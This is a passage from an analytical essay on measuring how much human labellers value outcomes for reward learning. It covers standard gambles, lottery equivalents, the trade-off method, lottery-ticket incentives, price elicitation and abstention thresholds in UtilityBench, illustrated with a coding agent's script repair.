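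Thoma therefore thinks the right attitude depends on whom the agent represents. An agent that acts for one user should be able to share that user's caution, perhaps through a personal risk setting. If the designer doesn't know the user's attitude, the agent could adopt the most cautious reasonable one. An agent that acts for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each choice. According to Thoma, respecting individual caution almost certainly produces worse results overall, but neutrality imposes choices that some users would reject even after careful thought.

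For script repairs, letting the user set the attitude to risk seems better than neutrality, because the user bears most of the loss and a cautious setting does little harm to anyone else. The case for neutrality is stronger in Thoma's rescue example, where more people would die if every centre were cautious.

### Which caution is worth keeping?

Few people would defend every attitude to risk that a label can contain. If the labeller treats an 80% chance as if it were 61%, she would probably want to be corrected, just as if she had misread the number. She would probably also want to be corrected if her choice changed when the developer renamed the offer or reversed the order of the options. Preserving these reactions would make the agent's behaviour depend on the design of the labelling screen.

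Considered caution is different because it remains after the odds are explained. The labeller may understand that 80 of every 100 scripts will be fully repaired and still think that avoiding a broken script matters more than the average result. According to Moscati and Zappia's *Between Worlds*, Ellsberg reported in 1961 that several reasonable decision makers had deliberate preferences that violated the standard theory, Savage's version of expected utility.

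A single choice can't show whether the caution behind it is a considered policy or a distortion of probability. Buchak's risk function represents the first and a probability weighting curve represents the second, but both enter the calculation in the same way. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that it can be hard to tell risk weighting from simple errors about probability.

A developer could try to distinguish deliberate caution from a reaction to the question by explaining the odds in several ways and letting the labeller revise her answer. Suppose she values the partial repair at 65 and at first demands an 85% chance of a full repair before she accepts the risky edit. After the explanation, she settles on 75%. The 10-point drop was probably a reaction to the question, but the remaining 10 points above 65 may be deliberate caution. The developer should ask whether the user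 shares that caution before building it into the agent or taking it out.

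## Which questions about gambles still give the right value?

A standard gamble compares a risky edit with a sure partial repair, so a labeller's caution distorts the value recorded for that repair. Decision theorists have tried to fix this while still using gambles. Lottery equivalents and the trade-off method put a gamble on both sides of the comparison, so that the distortion might cancel. Experimenters have also paid people in lottery tickets, which in theory should make them neutral about risk.

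### A gamble on both sides

McCord and de Neufville proposed the simplest repair in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). In the script example, we no longer offer the partial repair for certain. We offer a 50% chance of it, with a worse script otherwise, and look for the chance p of a full repair, again with a worse script otherwise, that the labeller finds equally good. If v is the value of the partial repair, expected utility gives:

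0.5 × v = p × 100, so v = 100 × p / 0.5

A labeller who goes by expected value names 32.5%, which correctly puts the partial repair at 65.

A fixed gamble cost makes no difference to this answer, because it lowers both options equally. With the cost at 20:

0.5 × 65 − 20 = 100p − 20, so p = 32.5%

The standard gamble gave 85 as the same labeller's value. Other reactions should cancel in the same way. If she finds it strange for an agent to quote odds, that applies equally to both options. Neither option contains a guaranteed repair that she could think of as already hers.

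Probability weighting does not cancel. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, a 50% chance counts as 42%, so she is indifferent when:

w(p) × 100 = 0.42 × 65 ≈ 27, so p ≈ 22%

The recorded value is then 100 × 0.22 / 0.5, or about 44. The curve shrinks a 50% chance but inflates a 22% chance, so a smaller p is enough to balance the two options. With the milder curve that Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted to choices about health, the recorded value would be about 56.

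*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) says that lottery equivalents reduce the effect of probability weighting but don't remove it. In this example, the lottery equivalent doesn't even reduce the error. It understates the value by 21 points, while the standard gamble overstated it by 20.

### Telling a gamble cost from probability weighting

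The errors are still useful because they differ by cause. The gamble cost and the weighting curve both gave 85 in the standard gamble, but in the lottery equivalent the gamble cost gives 65 and the weighting curve gives 44. If developers know from another source that the labeller values the partial repair at 65, they can ask both questions to find out which cause is distorting the answers.

Without that knowledge, two answers are not enough to determine how much a labeller values the repair. Suppose she answers 85 and then 65. She may value the repair at 65 and have a gamble cost of 20. But a labeller with no gamble cost who values the repair at 74 and weights probabilities with γ = 0.73 would give the same two answers.

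The health data have the same ambiguity. Students in a study by Bleichrodt and colleagues gave answers that implied a value of 0.68 for a health state in a standard gamble and 0.49 in a lottery equivalent. The value could be 0.49, with dislike of gambling adding 0.19 to the standard gamble result. It could also be about 0.62, with mild probability weighting (γ = 0.79), which predicts a median answer of 18% to the lottery equivalent, close to the actual median of 17%.

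A third question helps, and the table shows the value it would record for a partial repair truly worth 65, depending on the chance of getting that repair. The figures are calculated for an imaginary labeller and are not experimental results.

| Chance of the partial repair | With a gamble cost of 20 | With the 1992 weighting curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65 | 41 |
| 50% | 65 | 44 |
| 75% | 65 | 53 |
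| 90% | 65 | 64 |
| 100% (standard gamble) | 85 | 85 |

With a fixed penalty for gambling, the recorded value stays flat as the chance rises and then jumps at certainty, whereas with probability weighting it climbs all the way. Developers should therefore ask for lottery equivalents at two chances, such as 50% and 90%, as well as the standard gamble. For the labeller with a γ of 0.73, the answer at 90% would reveal the weighting because it would imply a value of 76 instead of 65.

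She would name a 68% chance of a full repair, while someone with a fixed cost would name 59%. People's answers vary enough between sessions that developers would need to ask many people, or ask the same person many times, to detect a difference of this size.

If a labeller both weights probabilities and dislikes gambling, the lottery equivalents still remove the effect of that dislike and leave only the error from weighting.

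### What happens close to certainty

McCord and de Neufville's results look like the fixed-cost column. According to Andreoni and Sprenger, the values did not vary systematically with the chance used, as long as it was below 100%, but they were consistently higher when a question included a sure option. However, McCord and de Neufville had only nine participants, and the money was imaginary.

Andreoni and Sprenger ran a larger test with 76 students and real payments. Each question described a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $30. On each line, the student chose between this gamble and a second one that paid either $30 or nothing, with the chance of $30 rising down the page. The line where the student switched to the second gamble gave the "uncertainty equivalent", the chance of $30 that the student considered as good as the first gamble.

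The researchers raised the chance of the smaller prize, $10, in steps from 5% to 100%. Expected utility predicts that the matching chance of $30 will fall in a straight line. The weighting curve predicts that it will fall more and more steeply as the $10 nears certainty. If people have a special liking for certainty, it should fall in a straight line and then jump up when the $10 is certain.

The average answers were 71% when the chance of $10 was 50%, 61% at 75%, 56% at 90% and 54% at 95%. When the $10 was certain, the average was also 54%. It should have been lower, since a sure $10 is plainly worse than a gamble that pays $30 one time in twenty and $10 otherwise. If the answers had kept falling at the rate they fell between 50% and 75%, the answer for a certain $10 would have been about 50%, so certainty added roughly 4 points on average. This is much less than the 20 points in the script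 example.

The average combines two groups of students. Of the 76 students, 29 valued a sure amount above a gamble with a 95% chance of that same amount and a 5% chance of a larger one, in at least one of the three sets of prizes. The other 47 students' valuations stayed close to a straight line throughout. The jump also depended on the prizes. With $10 and $50, the average valuations followed the straight line to the end.

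The 1992 estimates predict the answers to these questions poorly. They imply that the even gamble between $10 and $30 is as good as about an 84% chance of $30, well above the 71% that students named on average. Yet when the same students priced gambles against sure amounts, their answers produced the familiar probability-weighting curve, with γ at 0.73. The curve was more pronounced among students who favoured certainty more often, although the correlation was modest (magnitude 0.29). Some of what looks like probability weighting in standard questions may therefore be a reaction to the sure option.

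The layout of the experiment may have made the straight line fit better than it otherwise would have. Each packet listed the gambles in order from the lowest chance of the smaller prize to the highest, which made it easy to lower the answer by a similar amount on each page.

Shubatt and Yang's model of difficult comparisons can produce the same contrast, even for people who follow expected utility. Shubatt and Yang conclude that researchers should distrust the level of any single valuation but can learn from the difference between two valuations if the comparisons are equally difficult. They count uncertainty equivalents among the designs that meet this condition. This is a reason to base labels on the pattern across several answers rather than on a single figure such as 65 or 44.

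### Building a scale from equal steps

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method completely removes the effect of probability weighting, at least in the leading theories. It needs an outcome that can vary by degree, so suppose the labeller judges edits by the hours of work they save.

She compares two edits with the same chance p of working. Edit A saves x₁ hours if it works and none if it doesn't. Edit B saves 2 hours if it works and 1 hour if it doesn't. We adjust x₁ until she finds the edits equally good. If u is the value of a number of hours, then:

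w(p) × u(x₁) + (1 − w(p)) × u(0) = w(p) × u(2) + (1 − w(p)) × u(1)

Moving the terms around gives:

w(p) × (u(x₁) − u(2)) = (1 − w(p)) × (u(1) − u(0))

We then ask again with her own answer in place of the 2 hours. Edit B now saves x₁ hours if it works, and we look for the x₂ that makes edit A equally good:

w(p) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) = (1 − w(p)) × (u(1) − u(0))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by w(p), and writing x₀ for the original 2 hours, leaves:

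u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

The steps from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are worth the same to her. The weight w(p) cancels out, so we don't need to know it. A fixed penalty for gambling also cancels out, because each comparison subtracts it from both edits.

Two labellers may both value every extra hour equally but weight probabilities differently. One who treats a 50% chance as 50% would answer 3, 4 and 5 hours. One who treats it as 42% would need more compensation for the lost hour and would answer about 3.4, 4.8 and 6.1. Each labeller's answers rise in equal steps, so the method correctly shows that both value the hours in the same way.

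Suppose a labeller answers 4, 7 and 11 hours. If we value 2 hours at 0 and 11 hours at 100, then 4 hours are worth 33 and 7 hours are worth 67. Each further hour is worth less to her than the one before, but this does not measure her attitude to risk.

Developers don't have to state the chance. They can say that the edit "will probably work", or tie the hours to an event such as whether the user's tests pass. But the labeller must give the event the same weight in every question. Leaving the chance unstated suits coding agents, whose edits rarely come with reliable odds.

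Cumulative prospect theory adds two conditions. The hours saved when the edit fails must stay below all the values of x (or above them all), so that the results keep the same order. The results must also be all gains or all losses. A labeller who feels she is owed 5 hours would see smaller savings as losses, and loss aversion would then distort the steps.

The condition about order may matter less than the theory suggests. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, changed the order of payoffs and found that the relative weights changed by at most about 3% in either direction. The trade-off method gives equal steps whether or not order affects the weights, as long as the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

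### What the trade-off experiments found

Wakker and Deneffe tested the method on years of life with 54 students and medical residents. Participants imagined having one of two diseases and having to choose an operation before finding out which. With one disease, the usual operation gave five years and a new one gave two. With the other, the usual operation gave six years, and participants stated how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally attractive. Each answer then replaced the six years in the next question.

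The 41 people who remained after exclusions gave average answers of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grew from 5.3 years to 8.4, so later years were worth somewhat less. A second experiment asked finance researchers and economics students about investments whose returns depended on an election. Their answers showed a similar decline in the value of additional money.

In both experiments, participants also answered standard gambles about the amounts they had just named. The top two rows of the table give the average standard-gamble value of results worth 25, 50 and 75 on the trade-off scale. The other rows give the values calculated for each possible cause acting alone.

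| | Worth 25 | Worth 50 | Worth 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life (20 people) | 54 | 70 | 88 |
| Money (35 people) | 36 | 56 | 79 |
| Predicted by the 1992 weighting curve | 18 | 65 | 93 |
| Predicted by a gamble cost of 20 | 45 | 70 | 95 |
| Predicted by loss aversion (λ at 2.25) | 43 | 69 | 87 |

The loss-aversion row assumes that people treat the sure result as theirs and count anything below it as a loss.

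The standard gamble overstated every result, much more for years of life than for money. Because the trade-off method found similar values for both, Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people's greater caution about life comes from their reaction to the gamble rather than from how they value the years. An analyst who used only the standard gamble would have concluded that extra years lose their value quickly.

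Wakker and Deneffe attribute the discrepancy to people's attraction to certainty and their tendency to concentrate on probabilities when the answer is itself a probability. The 1992 curve can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that the standard gamble will understate the value of the least valuable result, and the opposite happened in both experiments. A gamble cost or loss aversion fits the answers about life better. The data aren't good enough to choose between those two explanations, because only 20 people answered the questions about life, nobody received real payment, and everyone answered the standard gambles last.

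*Equal Tails* offers some support for combining the methods. It describes a simple change to the older questions that gives all the gambles in a comparison the same range of results. In an experiment reported in the paper, the lottery equivalent with this change produced results consistent with the trade-off method. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that either method measures how good a result is once it has happened.

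### Errors that build up

Each question in the trade-off method contains the previous answer, so an error in one answer carries into the later ones. Wakker and Deneffe calculate that if the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth value will have three times the error of the first. By the same reasoning, the third value would have about 1.7 times as much.

Developers can check a sequence by repeating it with different results for the failed edit, such as half an hour instead of one hour. The steps can change size, but sequences from the same labeller should still imply the same values. Lottery equivalents avoid the problem because no question depends on an earlier answer.

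In the two experiments, 16 of 81 participants made every step the same size. Some may really have valued each year or dollar equally, but others may have taken a shortcut and added the same number each time, which would make the value look like a straight line whatever they thought. Paying people based on their answers to chained questions is also awkward, because a labeller who notices that her answers are reused in later questions can overstate the first one to increase the rewards in all the others.

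The need for a graded result is a bigger obstacle. The script has three possible results, and more questions can't place a partial repair exactly one step above a worse script if she doesn't think it belongs there. Measuring the results in hours of work saved gives a graded scale, but someone must then decide how many hours a partial repair is worth. Hours may also leave out part of what matters, such as the user's trust in a script that failed once.

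The developer can't fix both ends of the scale in advance either. In the life experiment, the analysis excluded four people because no lifespan was long enough to serve as their last answer. A labeller might find that no plausible edit saves enough hours to make up for the hour she loses.

Wakker and Deneffe describe a simpler compromise that Tversky and Fox used in 1995. On average, people give a chance of about one third its correct weight, so a gamble with that chance should give roughly the right value without a chain of questions. But an individual labeller may weight one third quite differently, and if the question compares the gamble with a sure result, a dislike of gambling itself would still lower the answer.

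### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists have also tried to remove the effect of people's attitude to risk by having participants earn lottery tickets instead of money. The lottery has only two results, a fixed prize or nothing. The statistician Cedric Smith suggested the idea in 1961, and Roth and Malouf used it in bargaining experiments in 1979.

Suppose each ticket gives a labeller a 1% chance of a $10 bonus, and she can take either 65 tickets for certain or an 80% chance of 100 tickets. The first option gives her a 65% chance of the bonus and the second an 80% chance. If we set the utility of $10 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, the expected utility of n tickets is n/100. Her utility is therefore linear in tickets, even if it is curved in money, and she should take the option with the higher expected number of tickets.

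This argument requires her to combine the chance of getting tickets and the chance that a ticket wins into one overall chance, which economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. If she does, she should choose the 80% chance even if she weights probabilities unevenly, because her weighting still ranks 80% above 65%. But if she considers only the chance of getting tickets, 65 tickets seem like a sure gain and she is as cautious as usual.

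Experiments disagree about whether tickets work:

- Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group in tickets and another directly in money. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality, and the difference grew when participants had easy access to the expected values.
- Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, stripped the procedure down to its simplest form. Their participants were generally risk averse with money, and tickets moved them significantly towards neutrality.
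- Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, used two standard tests of risk attitude. At most a third of participants behaved as if risk neutral, and the choices did not differ significantly from those that people made for money.

Even in the favourable result, people only moved towards risk neutrality, whereas the theory predicts that they would reach it. The simple design of Harrison and colleagues' experiment may explain why tickets helped there, since people can combine the two stages only if they notice both. Noticing both would be harder on a labelling screen with long code edits.

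### Scoring a labeller's stated odds

Tickets have a more natural use when developers want a labeller's honest estimate of the chance that an edit will work. In binarised scoring, she reports a probability q, and her chance of winning the bonus depends on what happens:

chance of the bonus = 1 − (q − result)²

The result is 1 if the edit works and 0 if it fails. If she believes the chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives her a 79% chance of the bonus, and no other report gives her a higher one. Paying the same score in money would tempt a risk-averse labeller to report a chance closer to 50%, because her payment would then vary less.

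But the incentive is weak. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers her chance of winning only from 79% to 75%. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that people reported less truthfully when they were fully informed about the incentives, and that they tended to err towards the middle. So a rule meant to remove one bias towards 50% can introduce another. Developers might do better to tell labellers only that an honest report gives them the best chance of the bonus.

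Neither use of tickets measures how good a partial repair is. To reward a labeller for the result of an edit, developers would first have to decide how many tickets each result earns, such as 65 for a partial repair and 100 for a full one, but those are the values they wanted to measure.

Tickets also correct only for the labeller's attitude to risk in her own pay. Most labellers earn the same amount whether the script works or breaks, so their pay carries no such risk. A labeller who picks the cautious edit to spare a stranger a broken script would have the same reason to do so if her bonus came in tickets.

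## Can results be valued without any gamble?

Lottery equivalents and the trade-off method keep the gamble and try to make the labeller's reaction to it cancel out. Developers could instead leave the gamble out of the question. They would ask the labeller to value each possible result as if it had already happened, take the probabilities from another source, such as test runs, and then combine the two:

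value of an output = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

In the script example, the labeller would inspect three finished scripts and value them at 0, 65 and 100. If similar edits have worked 80% of the time, the developers would calculate that the risky edit is worth 80. The labeller never sees the 80%, so she can't overweight or underweight it, and she has no gamble to avoid. Developers who think some caution is justified can add it when they combine the values.

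The approach depends on getting the 65 right, and ordinary preference labels can't supply it.

### Why an order isn't enough

Even if the labeller never makes a mistake, her choices between the finished scripts show only how she ranks them. She would rank them the same way whether the partial repair were worth 5, 65 or 95.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. In some environments, error-free comparisons between sure sequences of events reveal little more than the order of the rewards. In others, they reveal more because the rewards in a sequence add up. For example, someone who prefers two partial repairs to one full repair must value a partial repair more than half as much as a full one. But Skalse and colleagues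 conclude that, in general, such comparisons don't contain enough information to find the best behaviour when chance affects the results.

Preferences between gambles determine the value of every sequence except for the scale and the zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we set the worse script at 0 and the full repair at 100, the preferences determine a single value for the partial repair. But this result assumes that people rank gambles by expected value, and the experiments on certainty and probability weighting show that many don't.

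The Bradley-Terry formula uses labellers' mistakes in choosing between sure results to estimate how far apart those results are in value. If labellers rarely mistake the worse of two scripts for the better one, the formula places the scripts far apart. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, but only if the noise has exactly the form that the formula assumes.

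Which edit wins can depend on the assumed form of the noise in labellers' choices. Suppose labellers pick the partial repair over the worse script 99.9% of the time, and the full repair over the partial one 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then values the partial repair at 83, so the cautious edit beats the risky one. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the same choices give a value of 79, and the risky edit wins. If the chance of picking the better script rises linearly with the difference in value, the partial repair is worth only 62.

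Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to any use of choice frequencies to measure how much better one response is than another. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. A formula based on these frequencies would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also compare each pair only once, so they don't show how often people would choose the better response.

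Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only choices between responses can always find the model a developer prefers. For example, one model may be better on a medical question and another on a question of style. Two developers may agree on which response to each question is better but prefer different models, because one of them cares more about the medical question. Their labels would be identical, so any such method would select the same model for both and be wrong for one of them.

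### Asking for a price

To find out how much an improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers read pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's preference data and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For each pair, a labeller ranked the responses and entered the most she would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one.

The labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that naming a price took them 6% to 10% longer than making an ordinary choice. One labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34. Another pair, in which both responses accurately explained the term "nuclear family", got only 0.13.

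The reward model then learns scores whose differences match the prices. If w is the price of moving from the worse response to the better one, training minimises the average of:

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

On pairs not used in training, this method's squared error was 55.92% lower than that of a method trained on the choices alone. The prices therefore contain a pattern that the choices don't reveal. This doesn't show that the prices are right, because the researchers measured the error against more prices of the same kind.

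A smaller experiment gives more independent evidence. Labellers priced the differences between two models on three prompts and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the prices led to an acceptable model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for training on the choices. Ties counted as correct for both methods.

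Whitfill and Slocum trained full chatbots with both methods, and both chatbots favoured the preferred response in about 51% of held-out pairs. The chatbot trained on prices did better than the other when the researchers gave more weight to higher-priced improvements (57% against 53%), but worse on style (56% against 67%). This is what we would expect from a method that gives up small improvements to get large ones.

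### Are dollars equal steps?

If the labeller would pay $6.50 to turn the worse script into a partial repair and another $3.50 to turn that into a full repair, the partial repair is worth 65 on the usual scale. This assumes that every dollar matters equally to her, which economists call quasi-linear utility. Whitfill and Slocum make this assumption throughout.

Developers can test it by also asking her to price the whole improvement, from the worse script to the full repair. She should say $10. If she says $8, her $6.50 for the partial repair gives it a value of 81 instead of 65, and the cautious edit then beats the risky one.

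Assuming that each dollar is worth the same to a labeller is reasonable for small improvements to a script. It is less reasonable if the worst result is losing a year's research, which a labeller might give up a large part of her income to prevent. Labellers with different incomes may also name different prices for the same improvement. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, but this would also remove real differences in how much labellers care about the results.

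Nobody paid for a better response. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and paid prices, but agreement among their labellers on a small shared set was only about 67%. Some labels measured value relative to a reference improvement, set at 1, instead of in money, and the published dataset includes both kinds.

A more basic problem with the two-step approach is that the labellers priced responses rather than results. If the better response contains a medical claim that the labeller can't check, she is pricing something that may be false. Her price then reflects the risk as well as how much she values the result, and people seem especially wary of gambles when asked for prices. Developers would have to tell her whether the claim is true, or show her the finished script, before asking what it is worth.

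### Trading one result against another

People can also show how far apart results are in value by giving up some of one good thing to get more of another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used this method to learn what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts.

Earlier studies often asked which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses the means with the ends, since people care about what the system achieves and may not know which rule would achieve it. They therefore asked people to compare outcomes for the whole system. In one comparison, the second option gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 for the first, and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but it provided transplants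 to 55 fewer socio-economically disadvantaged patients each year.

The outcomes had six measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Every answer rules out some of the possible weights. If someone chooses the second option, its weighted advantages must add up to at least as much as its weighted disadvantages. The program chose each new question to shrink the remaining range of weights quickly.

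Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the task, making between 17 and 74 comparisons each, with an average of 39.8. On average, they gave years of life a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28 and the distance a heart travels 0.04. Each person then answered ten more questions. That person's weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding the questions they found too close to call.

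These choices between sure outcomes showed how much more people valued one outcome than another, as well as which they preferred. This was possible because the measures already had units, such as years and deaths, and the formula treats every unit of a measure as equally valuable. If preventing the first hundred deaths mattered more to someone than preventing the next hundred, the weights would not show it. Zilberstein and colleagues chose a simple formula partly because the number of questions needed to find the best outcome could grow exponentially with the number of measures if the formula could take any shape.

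They also checked whether the formula was too simple. They gave language models the explanations that thirteen participants had written for their choices, and the models could use any pattern they found. The best model predicted 79.2% of the answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. This is only mild support for the formula because so few people took part.

A labeller could trade off a script's quality against the user's time in the same way. Suppose she thinks a partial repair is as good as a full repair that arrives 7 minutes later, and a worse script is as good as a full repair that arrives 20 minutes later. The partial repair is then better than the worse script by 13 of the 20 minutes, so it is worth 65. Minutes may be easier to judge than dollars, but this calculation also assumes that each extra minute of delay is equally bad.

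Comparing totals also removes the gamble. A 67% survival rate is a gamble for one patient, but for a health system it is a known number of deaths. Labellers could likewise judge whole batches of scripts, although Oprea's experiment with boxes of money suggests that some labellers would misjudge the average.

### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) valued the results of factual answers in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark of 15,000 questions. A model can answer half of the questions and should refuse the other half, for example because the question rests on a false premise. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point. A wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on the question, and refusing an answerable question loses C points because the user must look for help elsewhere.

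If an answer to an answerable question has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. Refusing scores −C. Answering is at least as good when:

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, so p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If L is 9 and C is 0, the model should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. If C is 2 instead, the threshold falls to 70%. The table gives the threshold for several error costs, including 2, the benchmark's median, and 105, close to its maximum.

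| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Threshold if refusing costs 0 | Threshold if refusing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 105 | 99% | 97% |

Lei and colleagues use 2 as the standard penalty for refusing. At that setting, an error on a question with the median penalty is no worse than a refusal, so a model with information that the question is answerable should always guess. Models usually lack this information, however, and half the benchmark's questions reward refusal.

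Kalai and colleagues had already proposed a version of this rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question should state a confidence target t, and a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" should earn 0, and a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, which is the case above with L at 9 and C at 0. The same target applies to every question in a test, whereas UtilityBench sets a separate cost for each question.

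For the script, the alternative to the risky edit is the partial repair instead of refusing. The risky edit is worth making when its chance of success is at least (65 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 65%. In a standard gamble, the labeller states this chance and the value is calculated from it, whereas here the developers calculate the chance from the value.

### Where the error costs come from

Lei and colleagues set L by showing language models four questions at a time. The models picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on the answer. Psychologists and market researchers call this best–worst scaling. At least two models judged each of the 18,750 sets, and other models also judged the sets on which they disagreed.

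A Bradley-Terry model turned these picks into a score η for each question, and the researchers then calculated:

L = 2 × exp(η − median η)

The severity scores, which range from 0.07 to about 105, are inferred from judges' choices about which error is worse, not from direct measurements of harm. The distances between scores again depend on an assumption about noise in those choices. If judges would pick one error as worse than another nine times in ten, its score is nine times as high. Judges who consistently thought a wrong dose slightly worse than a wrong diagnosis would therefore produce a large gap between the two scores.

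Using the exponential also changes the relative spacing of the errors. Suppose three errors have costs of 1, 9 and 81. On this scale, the middle error is a tenth of the way from the mildest to the worst. Ordinary reward models use η itself as the score, which would put the middle error exactly halfway. We can't tell from the judges' picks which scale measures harm.

The researchers also had to decide how bad the median error is compared with the benefit of a right answer. They set this ratio at 2, partly because research on prospect theory found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. A developer who wanted to keep loss aversion out of the values might set it at 1. An error penalty of 9 would then become 4.5, and with no penalty for refusing, the confidence threshold for answering would fall from 90% to 82%.

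Twenty-five graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions, and the rank correlation between their order and the models' order was 0.71. The agreement also held within individual source datasets, so it doesn't just reflect a shared view that medical errors are worse than arithmetic errors. But a rank correlation compares only order, so people and models could rank the errors identically and still disagree about whether the worst one was ten or a hundred times as harmful as the median.

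The judges, too, were valuing uncertain outcomes rather than finished results. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the user acts on it, notices the mistake in time or has other safeguards. The judges had to guess how likely each of these was, so their picks reflect both those guesses and the value they placed on the results. To separate the two, developers would have to describe a specific harm, such as a patient who took twice the correct dose and spent a night in hospital, and estimate its probability separately.

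It seems unwise to let the model that gives the answer judge how bad a wrong answer would be. Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. One scored higher than it did with a simple reminder that it could refuse, and the other three scored lower.

### Where the probabilities come from

Once the results have values, the developers still need to estimate the chance of each one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to do this for factual answers. The researchers left a language model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged and trained a separate copy on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong to judge whether an answer was right. They then adjusted the copy's estimates using a further set of questions. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded a target of 65%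 or 85%.

They compared the trained copy with a filter based on the original model's own assessment of each answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the trained copy answered 30.9% of the questions and the filter answered 20.2%. Of those answers, 14.5% were wrong for the trained copy and 23.0% for the filter. The trained copy also did better than the filter on a second set, NQ-Open, but a system that never answered would have scored higher than both.

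Probabilities learned on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another. An agent's 80% success rate might have been measured on short, similar scripts. If its real chance on a user's longer script is 60%, the risky edit is worth 60 and the partial repair is the better choice. Developers who relied on the 80% figure would still train the agent to choose the risky edit, even if the labeller's value of 65 for the partial repair was correct.

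The two-step approach at least lets developers find this error. They can compare the 80% with what happens on longer scripts and correct it without collecting new labels. With an ordinary label, they can't tell what chance the labeller had in mind.

### When labellers look ahead

A labeller who sees a finished script may still think about what will happen to it next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such expectations affect preferences. Participants compared pairs of simulated clips in which a self-driving car legally drove the same route, once quickly and once more cautiously.

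Before the comparisons, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. Those who saw it crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who saw it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the analysis included only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

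The participants may have been sensible to consider the car's ability. Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should judge an action by what the trained agent will be able to do, because an agent that steers poorly shouldn't be taught to take a fast route along a cliff. In their simulations, agents usually did best when the labeller's assumption about their ability was nearly correct.

In the two-step approach, however, the agent's ability should enter through the probabilities. Otherwise, developers count it twice. Suppose the labeller has heard that one in five of the agent's repairs fails, so she values a finished full repair at 80 instead of 100. The developers then multiply by the 80% chance of success:

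0.8 × 80 = 64

The risky edit now falls just below the partial repair, although the labeller and the developers agree about both the odds and the script.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a person's wrong belief can also lead a learning method to infer the wrong reward. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. She wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left side of a grid will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a path to the left. A method that assumes she understands how the grid works would infer that she values the left side itself.

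Their alternative scores a sequence as the reward collected so far plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + V(final state)

Her mistake about the grid then goes into V, and r still records that she wants the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation recovers the person's goals even when her beliefs are wrong, provided that her goals fit a reward function and she judges each sequence by how she imagines it will continue, using a single picture of how the future works. In that picture, the starting point must also stop mattering in the long run, which fails if an edit can permanently destroy the user's files.

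For a short task like the script, developers may not need the model. They could tell the labeller that the agent has finished and the script won't change, and show her any later consequences that are part of the result. This leaves her less to guess, but she may still guess what happens next if she doesn't believe the description.

### Judging the result or the decision

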